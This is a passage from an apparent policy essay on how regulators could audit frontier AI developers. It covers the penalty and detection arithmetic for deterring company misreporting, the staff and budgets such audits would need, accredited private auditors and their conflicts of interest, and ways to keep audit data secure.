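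More frequent checks help too. If a regulator makes four independent checks a year, each with a 20% chance of success, the annual chance of detection is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the necessary penalty falls to about $169 million. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because an auditor who missed something in March for lack of access would probably miss it again in June.

Very large penalties could backfire if regulators sometimes punish honest companies. Suppose an honest company has a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty. Misreporting then raises the chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $667 million to deter it, and an honest company would expect to lose about $33 million on average. A company might then stop measuring its research automation altogether. A regulator could reduce this danger by not penalizing mistakes that companies correct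 before an auditor finds them.

Improving detection therefore seems safer than continually raising fines. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 40% would halve the necessary penalty to $250 million. An AAL-2 audit might cost about 1% of the $100 million the company stood to gain.

### Do public bodies have the staff and security?

A regulator would not need many people to do this. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. At that rate, a regulator could assess five developers twice a year with about six full-time staff. It would need more staff to verify the answers to more than one question or to test the models as well.

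Money is a bigger obstacle for the American institute than for Britain's AISI. Five AAL-2 audits a year would cost at least $5 million, half of the American institute's $10 million budget, and AAL-3 audits of the same companies would probably cost more than its entire budget.

Expertise may be the hardest thing to obtain. An auditor has to know which computing records matter, how a weak test can understate a model's ability, and when a researcher's explanation makes no sense. People with these skills are scarce, and developers can pay them far more than a government can. State agencies that receive summaries of internal risk under the new American laws would probably have to borrow experts or hire a private firm.

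Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the auditing to accredited private organisations, supervised by a new non-profit "auditor of auditors". It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. A regulator would then need only enough experts to question audits, since it would not have to carry out every audit itself.

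Private auditors have conflicts of interest, especially if the company they audit pays them and can later switch to a more lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. METR avoids direct payment and relies on donations, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens for its assessment.

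Security is a problem for both public and private auditors. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by code name. METR disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information was obtained in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

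At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a regulator doesn't need perfect security to be a reasonable place to keep a figure. But an auditor that works for several developers is an especially attractive target, since one successful attack could expose all of them.

Auditors can reduce the risk by working on company premises or on devices that the company monitors. Another option is the "clean team" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential records but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Secure computing environments could go further by letting an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system, but as of January they had used it only on small models that were not in commercial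 use.
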